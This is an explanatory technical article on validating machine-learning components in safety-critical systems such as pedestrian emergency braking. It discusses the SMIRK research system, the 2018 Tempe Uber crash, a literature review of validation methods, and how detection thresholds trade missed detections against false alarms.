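# Validating machine-learning components in safety-critical embedded systems: malfunctions, test methods and validation after deployment

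## What is being validated, and what validation means

A machine-learning component (ML component) is a system part whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules. The term includes the software and chip that run the fitted model. Cars use ML components to recognise people and lane markings, robots use them to locate parts and bystanders, and industrial machines use them to spot defects. Many of these machines are safety-critical, which *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines as meaning that a failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Validation means checking whether such a machine does what people need in the conditions where they use it.

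Emergency braking for pedestrians is an everyday example. A forward camera films the road, a neural network (a model whose millions of adjustable numbers are set by training on labelled images) picks out people, and the car brakes if it is about to hit one and the driver has not reacted. FMVSS 127, a safety standard issued by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2024, requires this function on all new light vehicles. It must work at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), in daylight and darkness (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency cited tests of 2025-model vehicles in which the systems struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency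 Braking Deadline* (2026).

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

Manufacturers rarely publish how their braking systems work internally. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a research braking system called SMIRK and documented it in full in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, so every part of it can be inspected. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against putting it in a real car.

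A radar tracks objects ahead, and software divides the distance to an object by the closing speed to get the time to collision. When that time drops below 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image, 752 by 480 pixels, to the neural network. The network is a version of YOLO, an off-the-shelf object detector, and it returns a rectangle around any region whose pedestrian score exceeds a set threshold. A second network then measures how far the image departs from the training images, and a few hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the software orders full braking. In a car without radar, tracking software has to link the rectangles from frame to frame to work out where the person is heading and how fast.

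In a production car, the network runs on an embedded chip, a computer built into the machine for a fixed job. This adds constraints that a network on a research server does not face. SMIRK must process at least 10 images per second, so it has at most 100 milliseconds for each, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 1.9 metres. An answer that misses this deadline by half a second counts as wrong, even if it is otherwise correct. Memory, electrical power and cooling are also limited, which pushes designers towards smaller networks. Borg and colleagues chose a small YOLO variant, with about 7.5 million parameters in a 14-megabyte file, as the best compromise between speed and accuracy. The network's output also controls a moving car, and nobody can undo an emergency stop on a busy road once it has begun.

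### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

Validation checks that a system does what is needed in its real conditions of use, whereas verification checks that it meets its written specification. *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen et al., 2021) uses a definition from an IEEE standard, under which validation ensures that stakeholders' "true needs and expectations are met". The review also includes measures that continue after deployment, which it calls continuous validation.

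SMIRK's test results show that a system can meet its specification and still hit a pedestrian. The specification requires emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path, the network recognised the person in the first possible frame and the car braked every time, so it met the specification in all 25. In two of them, it still hit the pedestrian. One pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car doing 16 metres per second, which left about one second; the other started 15 metres away. Better detection would not have helped, because the car had no room to stop. Whether a system with such limits is good enough to sell has to be judged in validation, because meeting the specification does not establish it.

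In machine learning, "validation" has a narrower meaning. Developers train a model on part of their labelled data and hold back another part, the validation set, to tune its settings. The SMIRK team trained on roughly 80% of its development images and used the remaining 27,843 to choose the score above which the network reports a pedestrian. Engineers from another company then tested the finished model on 208,884 further images, which showed pedestrian figures absent from the training images. The assurance method they followed calls this last set "verification data", which can confuse newcomers. Both the validation and verification sets measure generalisation, meaning how well the model performs on images it did not learn from, but neither tests whether a car brakes. Myllyaho and colleagues therefore distinguish model validation from system validation.

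### An accurate detector that brakes too late

Suppose testers film 20 people from a parked car. Each person steps into view 20 metres ahead and takes five seconds to cross, so filming at 10 frames per second produces 1,000 frames. The detector finds the person in 950 of them, or 95%, which is above the 93% that SMIRK's requirements set for pedestrians within 80 metres.

Everything now depends on where the 50 misses fall. If they are scattered singly, each costs a tenth of a second at most. They could also be the first ten frames of five crossings, in which case the car brakes a full second late for one person in four. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with braking at 7 m/s² and no delay in the brakes themselves, the car needs v²/2a = 13.8 metres to stop. A car that brakes at once halts 6 metres short of the person. A car that brakes one second late has only 6.1 metres left and hits the person at about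 37 km/h. *HABIT* (2025), a simulator benchmark for traffic with pedestrians, uses a formula fitted to injury data in which the probability of serious injury is 1/(1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288v)), with the impact speed v in metres per second. Here it gives about 46%. (The formula is rough at the bottom end, where it still gives 4% for a speed of zero.)

Several recent metrics are designed to capture this difference. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates a missed object by the hardest braking the vehicle would have needed at any point during the miss. In the example, that figure rises from 4.8 m/s² when the person appears to 15.8 m/s² a second later, well above what tyres can achieve on a dry road. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes detection time in its score because slower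 detection leaves fewer possible manoeuvres.

SMIRK's requirements also limit clustered misses. The component may miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of runs of five consecutive images. The late detector above does so in 45 of its 920 runs, or 4.9%, so it fails despite its 95% accuracy. On the final test images, SMIRK's network alone missed more than once in 0.13% of runs, but the network together with the check for unfamiliar images did so in 2.3%. SMIRK's makers still conclude that it meets all its requirements. The published results compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3% rather than the 1% in the written requirement.

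A fatal crash shows the same gap between detecting and braking. On 18 March 2018 an experimental automated car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. At each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 29 metres at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s². The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms. The car hit her at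 39 mph. The logged classifications came from radar and lidar (a laser scanner), not from a camera, and a human operator was supposed to be watching the road. The crash is still relevant here because the car detected her in ample time and the system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip.

Tests on recorded images miss errors that build up over time, because the component's output cannot change the next image. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compared tests of three older steering networks on recorded images with tests in which the networks drove a simulated car. The pass/fail results differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. One network passed 57 of 90 scenarios on recorded images but failed them in simulation, and none showed the reverse. Small steering errors had added up in the simulation, because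 each one changed the next image the network received.

### Why learned components resist ordinary testing

Ordinary software testing compares a program with a specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for "recognise a pedestrian". Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that people understand such categories partly through examples, and that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures them. The training images therefore serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete. Engineers can still write partial rules. Salay and colleagues suggest discarding any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet, and SMIRK similarly rules out flying people.

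Testers also need a test oracle, a way to determine the correct output for a given input. This is trivial for a sorting program, but for a photograph somebody has to draw the correct rectangle by hand, and even a careful driver may be unsure whether the car should brake for a person hesitating at the kerb. Myllyaho and colleagues note that the oracle problem gets worse for systems that adapt or run unattended for long periods, since the desired outcome may be unknowable in advance. A simulator reduces the difficulty because it holds the exact position of every object, but it does not remove it. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the network's rectangle and the true one, divided by the total area the two cover, reached 0.5. In one image the network had found the pedestrian, but this ratio was 0.3, apparently because a single pixel below the visible arm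 had stretched the true rectangle. The test therefore recorded a false alarm, even though braking would have been right on the road.

Testers also cannot try every input. A camera image of SMIRK's size, with three colour channels of 256 levels each, can take about 10 to the power of 2.6 million different values. Even a coarse description of the scenes, in which Borg and colleagues sorted their pedestrian scenarios by six properties such as starting point, crossing angle and car speed, with three to six classes each, gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25, selected so that every pair of classes would occur at least once, but that would take at least 30 runs, because six types of pedestrian and five crossing angles already make 30 pairs. Testers of conventional software also sample, but they can read the code to judge which inputs it treats alike. The National Academies observe that inspecting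 the internals of a large network does not reveal where the gaps are.

The network's behaviour in those gaps depends on its data. The only non-human object in SMIRK's development images was a cylinder. When the team tested the network on cones and spheres, it labelled some of them as pedestrians. It raised false alarms in 0.42% of images within 80 metres, when the requirement allowed 0.1%. The check for unfamiliar images reduced the rate to 0.012%. The network therefore failed this requirement on its own, but the component that contains it passed, which is one reason to be clear about what is under test.

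### Faults, hazards and the standards behind them

Safety engineers describe how things go wrong as a chain. A fault is a defect or a disturbance, such as a flipped bit in the memory that holds the network's parameters. An error is the incorrect internal state that results, here an empty list of pedestrians when a pedestrian is in view. (Machine-learning texts use "error" for any wrong output.) A failure occurs when the system no longer delivers its service, which here means that the brakes stay off. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a car that does not brake for people.

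Judging hazards requires an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane rural road under an overhead sun, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. It excludes darkness, so SMIRK could fully meet its own specification and still fail FMVSS 127's requirements for darkness.

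ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which it ties to faults such as the flipped bit. Engineers grade each hazard by severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it matters) and controllability (whether the driver or others can still avert the harm). Together, the grades determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian to be very severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. They judged needless braking to be severe and almost impossible to control. At the highest severity and exposure, that difference in controllability alone separates level B from level D, so needless braking can require more rigorous development than a missed pedestrian. Rating a missed pedestrian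 as easy to control assumes an attentive driver. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers become complacent when they overrate their assistance systems, and in Tempe the operator was looking down until about a second before the crash.

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiency, where a hazard arises although nothing is broken. A working camera and a correctly running network may fail to detect a person in a dark coat at night. The Tempe software is another example, because it discarded the woman's track as designed. The standard directs engineers to verify the system against known hazardous scenarios and to use validation to search for unknown ones. It covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. "Malfunction" in the broad sense of any departure from what is needed includes the problems both standards address.

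ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for electronic safety systems that is also the basis for rules in railway and other industries. Newer standards address AI directly. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. The National Academies compare the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ expected of critical subsystems with the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark. The two figures have different units, since such limits normally count dangerous failures per hour and the benchmark counts misclassified images. Converting image errors to an hourly rate does not close the gap. A camera at 10 frames per second delivers 36,000 images an hour, so a detector that erred on one image in ten thousand would still get three or four wrong every hour. Most of those errors would have no consequence, because the radar detects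 nothing in the car's path or because the detector gets the next frame right.

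## What published studies report about malfunctions and test methods

The cases of SMIRK and the Tempe car don't show how developers generally test machines of this kind. Myllyaho and colleagues looked more broadly, collecting 90 papers on AI systems. For each system, they recorded what a malfunction could cause and how the developers had validated it.

### Choosing the 90 papers

The reviewers searched Scopus in November 2019, Web of Science in February 2020, and the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore in March 2020. A paper had to match three groups of search terms. The first covered AI in general or a prominent use of it, such as robots or self-driving cars. The second required "validation" together with "verification", "testing" or "v-model", because "validation" alone returned too many papers about held-out data. The third ("user", "customer", "industrial", "industry") favoured systems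 meant for practical use. The search found 1,164 papers, not counting duplicates.

The first author then reduced this set in three steps. Screening titles, abstracts and keywords left 372 papers that validated an AI system or offered a way to do so. The AI had to be part of a larger system or usable on its own, which excluded, for example, a network that only recognises dogs in stock photos. The first author then read the full texts and removed papers that were shorter than six pages, came from workshops or symposia, or did not validate the system they described, which left 142.

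In the last step, the reviewers graded the papers for realism on a six-level scale and kept the 90 that reached level 4 or higher. In their example of an obstacle-avoiding robot, a test in any room with a single box would earn level 2, a carefully designed obstacle course level 4, and a test in an industrial facility level 5. Level 6 requires that someone in industry actively uses the system.

Of the 90 papers, 21 cover robots, 12 cover industrial systems and 10 cover cars. The others include papers on commercial software, medical tools and wearable devices. According to the review's appendix, the systems in 77 papers use machine learning, those in six do not, and seven cases are unclear.

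### The worst probable outcome

The reviewers gave each system one malfunction impact, the worst probable outcome. For a drone that checks whether crops are ripe, the impact is economic, because the probable malfunction is misjudging the crop, which costs the farmer money. The drone could also fall on somebody and kill them, but the reviewers considered that improbable.

The appendix gives the rating of every system, which makes it possible to count the three groups of machines separately:

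| Malfunction impact | Cars | Robots | Industrial systems | Other systems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| Lethal | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Nuisance | 0 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| Harmful | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Mission-critical | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Environmental | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unspecified | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
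| Total | 10 | 21 | 12 | 47 | 90 |

These numbers are the reviewers' judgements of what could happen. The 17 lethal systems are those they thought could plausibly kill somebody, and the table does not show how often any of them failed.

None of the 12 industrial systems is rated lethal, but this reflects the systems in the category and not every industrial use of ML. Eight of them do recognition or classification, such as measuring the thickness of a froth layer or the progress of a tunnel, where a wrong answer mostly costs money. Machines that move among people tend to be listed under robots. For example, one of the two robot systems rated harmful manages guided vehicles in warehouses. An industrial arm whose ML component determines whether a worker is within reach would deserve a far worse rating than a froth gauge.

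Giving each system a single label also hides malfunctions. An emergency braking system can miss a pedestrian or brake when nobody is there, but the rule records only the worse outcome, so the needless stop is not counted. Bias can also go unrecorded, because a detector that missed some groups of pedestrians more often than others would still be rated "lethal". The three systems that did receive the bias label are a game that helps screen children for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, a wrist-worn activity recogniser and a tool that repairs formal models of software.

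Another rater might well have graded some systems differently. The reviewers rated a robot that inspects railway couplers as a nuisance case and a system that detects defects in metal structures as mission-critical, although a missed crack could be serious in either.

### Four ways to validate before release

Myllyaho and colleagues sorted the validation methods in 90 papers into four families: simulation (31 papers), trial (55), model-centred validation (15) and expert opinion (3). The counts add up to more than 90 because 13 papers combined methods, and all 13 included a trial. The table breaks down the families and shows how each applies to emergency braking.

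| Method | Papers | Applied to emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual simulation | 18 | The software brakes a simulated car for a simulated pedestrian |
| Hardware-in-the-loop simulation | 4 | The real camera or chip receives a simulated road |
| System-in-the-loop simulation | 9 | The complete car reacts to an artificial scene |
| Trial in a mock environment | 19 | The complete car drives at a dummy on a replica street |
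| Trial in a real environment | 36 | The complete car drives in ordinary traffic |
| Model-centred validation | 15 | The network labels stored images |
| Expert opinion | 3 | Outside specialists judge which errors drivers could tolerate |

Most of the papers on cars and robots used simulation. According to the review's appendix, eight of the ten car papers used simulation and five ran a trial, while 13 of the 21 robot papers used simulation and 14 ran a trial. The appendix lists no model-centred validation for these 31 papers, but a summary table in the review lists it for one car paper. Of the 12 industrial systems, seven were tested in a trial and five with a model-centred test.

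Developers tested only five of the 17 potentially lethal systems in a real environment, fewer than the risk might suggest. They tested three more in mock environments and validated eight in simulation alone. The remaining system, which monitors the mental state of professional drivers, was supported only by expert opinion. Developers have good reason to limit real-world trials, since testing an unproven braking system on real pedestrians would endanger them. As a result, the evidence for the most dangerous systems often depends on how faithful the simulator is, which the reviewers, citing one of their 90 papers, say is hard to prove.

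Some of the categories are looser than their names suggest. "Trial in a real environment" includes tests on data that developers gathered as the finished system would, such as camera measurements of chlorophyll in salad leaves. By that rule, a test on footage of pedestrians from a car's own camera could count as a trial even if the system was not connected to the brakes. The reviewers also acknowledge that the line between a system-in-the-loop simulation and a trial in a mock environment can be arbitrary. Those two categories contain 28 papers.

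The papers rarely mention ordinary software tests, such as unit tests (which check one piece of code), integration tests and regression tests (which check that an update has not broken something that used to work). The reviewers doubt that developers skipped these tests altogether. They suspect that authors did not consider them important enough to report, perhaps because it makes little sense to test for one fixed output when a system has many acceptable answers.

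### Continuous validation

Continuous validation means all measures that check or secure correct behaviour after deployment. Myllyaho and colleagues treat it separately because deployed systems encounter situations that their developers never tested, and because some systems change their own behaviour in use, so an approval given at release may no longer apply. The term is not standard, and other authors use "online testing" or "monitoring".

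The definition covers both failure monitors and safety channels. A failure monitor watches the running system and alerts someone when it appears to malfunction. A safety channel is a simpler backup controller that takes over when the main one is judged unsafe. The backup may prevent an accident, but unless it also records its interventions, the manufacturer does not learn that the main controller keeps failing. One product can have both. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images and its rule for rejecting detections of pedestrians in mid-air would both meet the definition if the system ever ran in a real car.

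Only 14 of the 90 papers describe continuous validation. Five use a safety channel, four use a failure monitor, two restrict the system's outputs, two restrict its inputs, one duplicates components, and one lets several components vote. These counts add up to 15 because one car paper uses two methods. Eight of the 14 papers concern robots, four concern cars, one concerns an industrial system, and one concerns an agricultural system. Six of the 17 potentially lethal systems have some form of continuous validation.

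Somebody looking for proven methods of validation after deployment would find few in this literature, and the reviewers add that most of the descriptions are cursory. The low number does not show that developers neglect their systems after release, because many of the papers stop at the first validation and 13 mainly present a test method, which left little reason to discuss later operation.

### How far to trust the counts

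One person did most of the selection and coding and discussed only unclear cases with colleagues. Some of the review's counts are also inconsistent. Model-centred validation has 16 papers in the text, 15 in a summary table and 14 in the appendix, where a login system based on mouse movements is listed under trials instead. There are 11 simulated robot systems in the text but 13 in the tables, and the conclusion gives 13 papers with continuous validation instead of 14. These differences are too small to change any finding. The impact ratings are less reliable, because each depends on one reader's judgement of what is probable.

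Most of the evidence comes from academic settings. Sixty-five papers reached only level 4, a realistic but not real environment, 22 reached level 5, and three described systems in active industrial use. All ten car papers are at level 4, although the review lists two of them under trials in a real environment, which does not fit its own scale. According to the appendix, 77 of the 90 papers (76 according to the text) do not discuss the validity of their own results. Readers therefore cannot tell from those papers how far a successful test result would apply to other roads or factories.

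The search terms included "robot" and "self-driving car", so the large share of robots and cars in the sample is weak evidence of how common they are in industry. The search covered databases of scientific papers, so it left out accident investigations such as the one into the Tempe crash. It also ended in March 2020 and missed everything that manufacturers and researchers have published since.

### Comparison with other reviews

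Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020), in *Testing machine learning based systems*, analysed 70 papers that propose ways to test machine-learning systems. Of these, 64% test the model alone, 27% test the whole system, and only one paper tests several interacting models. In the sample of Myllyaho and colleagues, by contrast, only one paper in six uses model-centred validation, most likely because they excluded most papers about isolated models at the start. Their numbers therefore describe how researchers validate complete systems and are not evidence that the field as a whole has moved beyond testing models.

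The two reviews agree more closely on operation after release. Riccio and colleagues found that eight of 70 papers (11%) covered monitoring a system in use, and six of those were about detecting inputs or situations unlike those the system was built for. The other review found 16%, using the wider definition of continuous validation. Both searches are old, but they used different search terms and rules and still found that researchers wrote mainly about testing before release.

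Riccio and colleagues also had two people assess every candidate paper. In a stricter final check, they discarded 31 of the 78 papers that had passed the first selection. They then followed citations and found 23 more relevant papers that their database search had not returned. A single reader using only a database search may therefore keep unsuitable papers and miss relevant ones. Myllyaho and colleagues did not follow citations, so they probably missed relevant work too, although nobody can say how much.

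Reviews that start from safety standards find other gaps. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2020) compares 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 with the goals of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the industrial safety standard. Many of the papers addressed correctness and fault tolerance, but none addressed common-cause failure, which matters for every method that relies on duplicated parts. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several components at once, as when low sun blinds both cameras of a redundant pair.

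Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 with an emphasis on transport. They found that researchers mostly studied topics such as robustness, uncertainty and explainability separately, on a narrow range of datasets and models. At the time they knew of no method for certifying ML software in the strict sense, where a third party confirms in writing that a product meets specified requirements. They left out hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in a chip's memory.

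Newer reviews tend to be narrower. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers hazards in automated driving that arise even though nothing is broken. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which also draws on company publications, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) cover operation after release, where the 2021 review found least. The 2026 review includes a monitoring method only if practitioners developed or used it, or if there is evidence of real-world deployment. After removing duplicates, the reviewers screened 6,860 studies and added 34 to their collection. Eighteen of the 34 came from outside the academic literature, a kind of source that Myllyaho and colleagues largely excluded. Some of the continuous validation missing from their 90 papers may therefore exist in industry and be described in sources they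 did not search.

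## Missed hazards, false alarms and bias

Myllyaho and colleagues labelled each system by the worst outcome they thought probable. Testers also need to know which errors lead to those outcomes. A pedestrian detector misses a hazard when it fails to detect somebody in the car's path, which can be lethal. It raises a false alarm when it reports somebody who is not there, which is usually a nuisance. It is biased if it makes errors more often for one group of people than for another.

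The miss rate is the number of people the detector overlooked divided by the number present. Testers count false alarms per frame or per hour of driving. They usually measure bias as the difference between two groups' miss rates, which fairness researchers call the equal opportunity difference. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, explain that this measure leaves out false alarms because a false detection doesn't correspond to a real person, so testers can't assign it to a group.

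### One threshold, two kinds of error

A person detector gives each possible person a score from 0 to 1 and reports those that score above a threshold. A low threshold lets through people who are barely visible in the dark, but also signposts and shadows. Raising it removes the signposts and some of the people. The numbers below are invented, for a detector tested on 1,000 frames with one person in each and 100,000 frames with no people.

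| Threshold | People missed | False detections | False detections per hour at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 (2%) | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| 0.5 | 50 (5%) | 100 | 108 |
| 0.7 | 120 (12%) | 10 | 11 |

No row is best on both counts. Only a better detector, or more information from another sensor, can reduce both errors at once.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how often eight detectors missed pedestrians at different detection thresholds, using 34,720 street images from 31 European cities. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians at least 60 pixels tall. At thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, ALFNet's miss rates were 7%, 34%, 44% and 61%, and Cascade R-CNN's were 1%, 6%, 8% and 11%. The study gives no false-alarm counts for comparison. At a threshold of zero, every candidate the network outputs counts as a detection, so a 1% miss rate there is little evidence of how well a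 usable system would perform.

The same threshold also has different effects in different detectors. A third detector, MGAN, missed 42% of people at a threshold of 0.25 and 47% at 0.75, so few of its correct detections scored between those values. A team that replaces one network with another and keeps the old threshold may therefore greatly change the balance between missed detections and false alarms without noticing.

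If the score were a true probability p that somebody is in the car's path, the best threshold for braking would depend on the harm done by each kind of error. If a needless stop does harm F and failing to brake for a person does harm M, braking has the lower expected harm when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, that is, when p exceeds F/(F + M). If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

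Such a low threshold has two problems. Network scores are often poor estimates of probability. Repeated needless stops also increase F, because they lead drivers to override the system or switch it off, so it no longer protects anyone.

### Requiring three detections in a row

Designers can also make the car wait for confirmation before braking. At 30 frames a second, a camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so one false detection per 1,000 frames makes 108 an hour. Suppose the car brakes only after three detections in a row. If false detections are independent from frame to frame, the probability of three in a row is one in a billion, which gives about one false stop every 9,300 hours. Waiting for the two extra frames delays braking by 0.07 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.9 metres.

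Even at this low rate, most automatic stops can be false, because real emergencies are also rare. If a driver needs automatic braking once in 50,000 hours and the car makes one false stop every 9,300 hours, it makes about five false stops for every necessary one.

The calculation fails because successive frames show almost the same scene. A shadow that resembles a person in one frame still resembles a person a thirtieth of a second later. If the average stays at one false detection per 1,000 frames but each has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame, the 108 false detections an hour form 54 runs with an average length of two frames. A quarter of those runs reach a third frame, so the car brakes falsely 13.5 times an hour. Even with a 10% chance of recurrence, the car brakes falsely about once an hour, thousands of times as often as it would if the errors were independent.

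Reports from drivers point to triggers that last or recur. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) examined sudden slowdowns in Tesla cars. Its closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), notes that many complaints described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. In an earlier set of complaints, about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example as an oncoming truck approached in the distance, according to a Washington Post analysis reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Automotive Fleet adds that the braking often happened repeatedly in a single drive. These accounts make it a poor assumption that frame errors are independent, but they give no figure for how strongly the errors cluster because they describe whole slowdowns rather than single frames.

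Waiting for confirmation also causes a longer delay for people who are hard to see. If the detector finds a person in a fraction p of frames, the average wait for three detections in a row is (1 − p³)/(p³(1 − p)) frames, again assuming independence. For someone it finds in 95% of frames, such as a clearly visible adult, the wait is 3.3 frames, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about a metre further than if a single detection were enough. For someone it finds in half of frames, as may happen with a half-hidden child, the wait is 14 frames instead of two. The 12 additional frames take 0.4 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 5.6 metres.

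### Delayed braking in Tempe

Uber's engineers accepted a one-second delay, much longer than two frames. Their software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The NTSB found that the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

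After that second, the car was designed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this raised the impact speed. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. Immediate full braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. However, deceleration could increase at only 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

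Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped little. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, and with that setting the same calculation gives about 23 mph. The injury formula that the HABIT benchmark uses gives a probability of serious injury of about 86% at 39 mph, 79% at 35 mph and 46% at 23 mph. These estimates ignore the woman's movement, which might have taken her out of the car's path.

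The software lost more time earlier, when it tracked her for about four seconds without predicting that she would cross. According to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operators reported that they occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

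The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining this with the rule against braking to soften a crash, which left the inattentive operator as the only protection.

Uber shortened the delay in steps and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. If that result is right, better recognition would have let the car brake in time in this case without accepting more false alarms. However, the engineers already knew what the software had to recognise,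 so the simulation does not show how it would handle other unusual pedestrians.

### Needless braking and the car behind

A false stop mainly endangers whoever is following. Suppose the driver behind copies the front car's slowdown exactly but begins 1.5 seconds later. The gap then shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. Losing 20 mph (8.9 m/s) shortens it by 13 metres, and a full stop from 50 km/h shortens it by 21 metres. If both cars brake equally hard to a full stop, the follower therefore hits the front car whenever the time gap is shorter than the follower's reaction time. Many drivers keep a gap of little more than a second.

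On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla cars that slowed without a visible reason while adaptive cruise control or a more extensive Tesla driving function was switched on. It had received 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars of the 2021 and 2022 model years and knew of no crashes, according to its *ODI Resume* (2022), although the closing document gives 314 complaints for the same date.

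NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the case covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, most of them reported by Tesla. A car travelling at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The agency identified no collisions and found that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause one. It also stated that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

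Complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the problem, which may explain part of the decline. But complaints are a poor measure of how often the cars actually braked. NHTSA observed that they rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, and The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that the agency does not verify what owners report.

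This outcome supports the "nuisance" label for short slowdowns. It is weaker evidence about emergency braking, which NHTSA treated as a separate function in these cars. A partial slowdown that the driver can cancel with the accelerator shortens the gap to the vehicle behind far less than a full emergency stop does.

Uber's record lists 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Needless braking would produce this pattern, but so would cautious driving or ordinary city traffic. The NTSB gives no causes for the 25 collisions, so they do not establish how dangerous false stops are. The arithmetic shows that a false stop endangers the following driver, but neither record shows how often it leads to a crash.

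### Protection that people switch off

False alarms can also kill indirectly, by leading people to disable the protection. Tesla drivers typically responded to an unexpected slowdown by pressing the accelerator, which NHTSA describes as an override. This was sensible when the road was clear, but a driver who has learned to do it by reflex might also do it when the car has detected a real hazard.

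In factories, too, false alarms can lead workers to bypass a safety system. In a hypothetical robot cell, a camera stops the arm whenever a worker comes within reach. If the camera causes one false stop every ten minutes and each restart takes 30 seconds, an eight-hour shift loses 24 minutes. A crew with a production target then has a reason to leave the cell in maintenance mode, where the camera can't stop the arm.

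Suppose the camera misses 1% of workers who enter. If the crew bypasses it for a tenth of the shift, and workers enter just as often during that time, the arm fails to stop for 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9% of them. A less sensitive setting that misses 3%, but causes so few false stops that nobody bypasses it, would be more than three times as safe. The two settings are equally safe if the crew bypasses the sensitive one for about 2% of the time, or ten minutes per shift. Workers are also most likely to bypass the camera when they need to enter the cell, so the real failure rate could be higher than 10.9%. Someone who compared only the camera's miss rates would choose the more dangerous setting.

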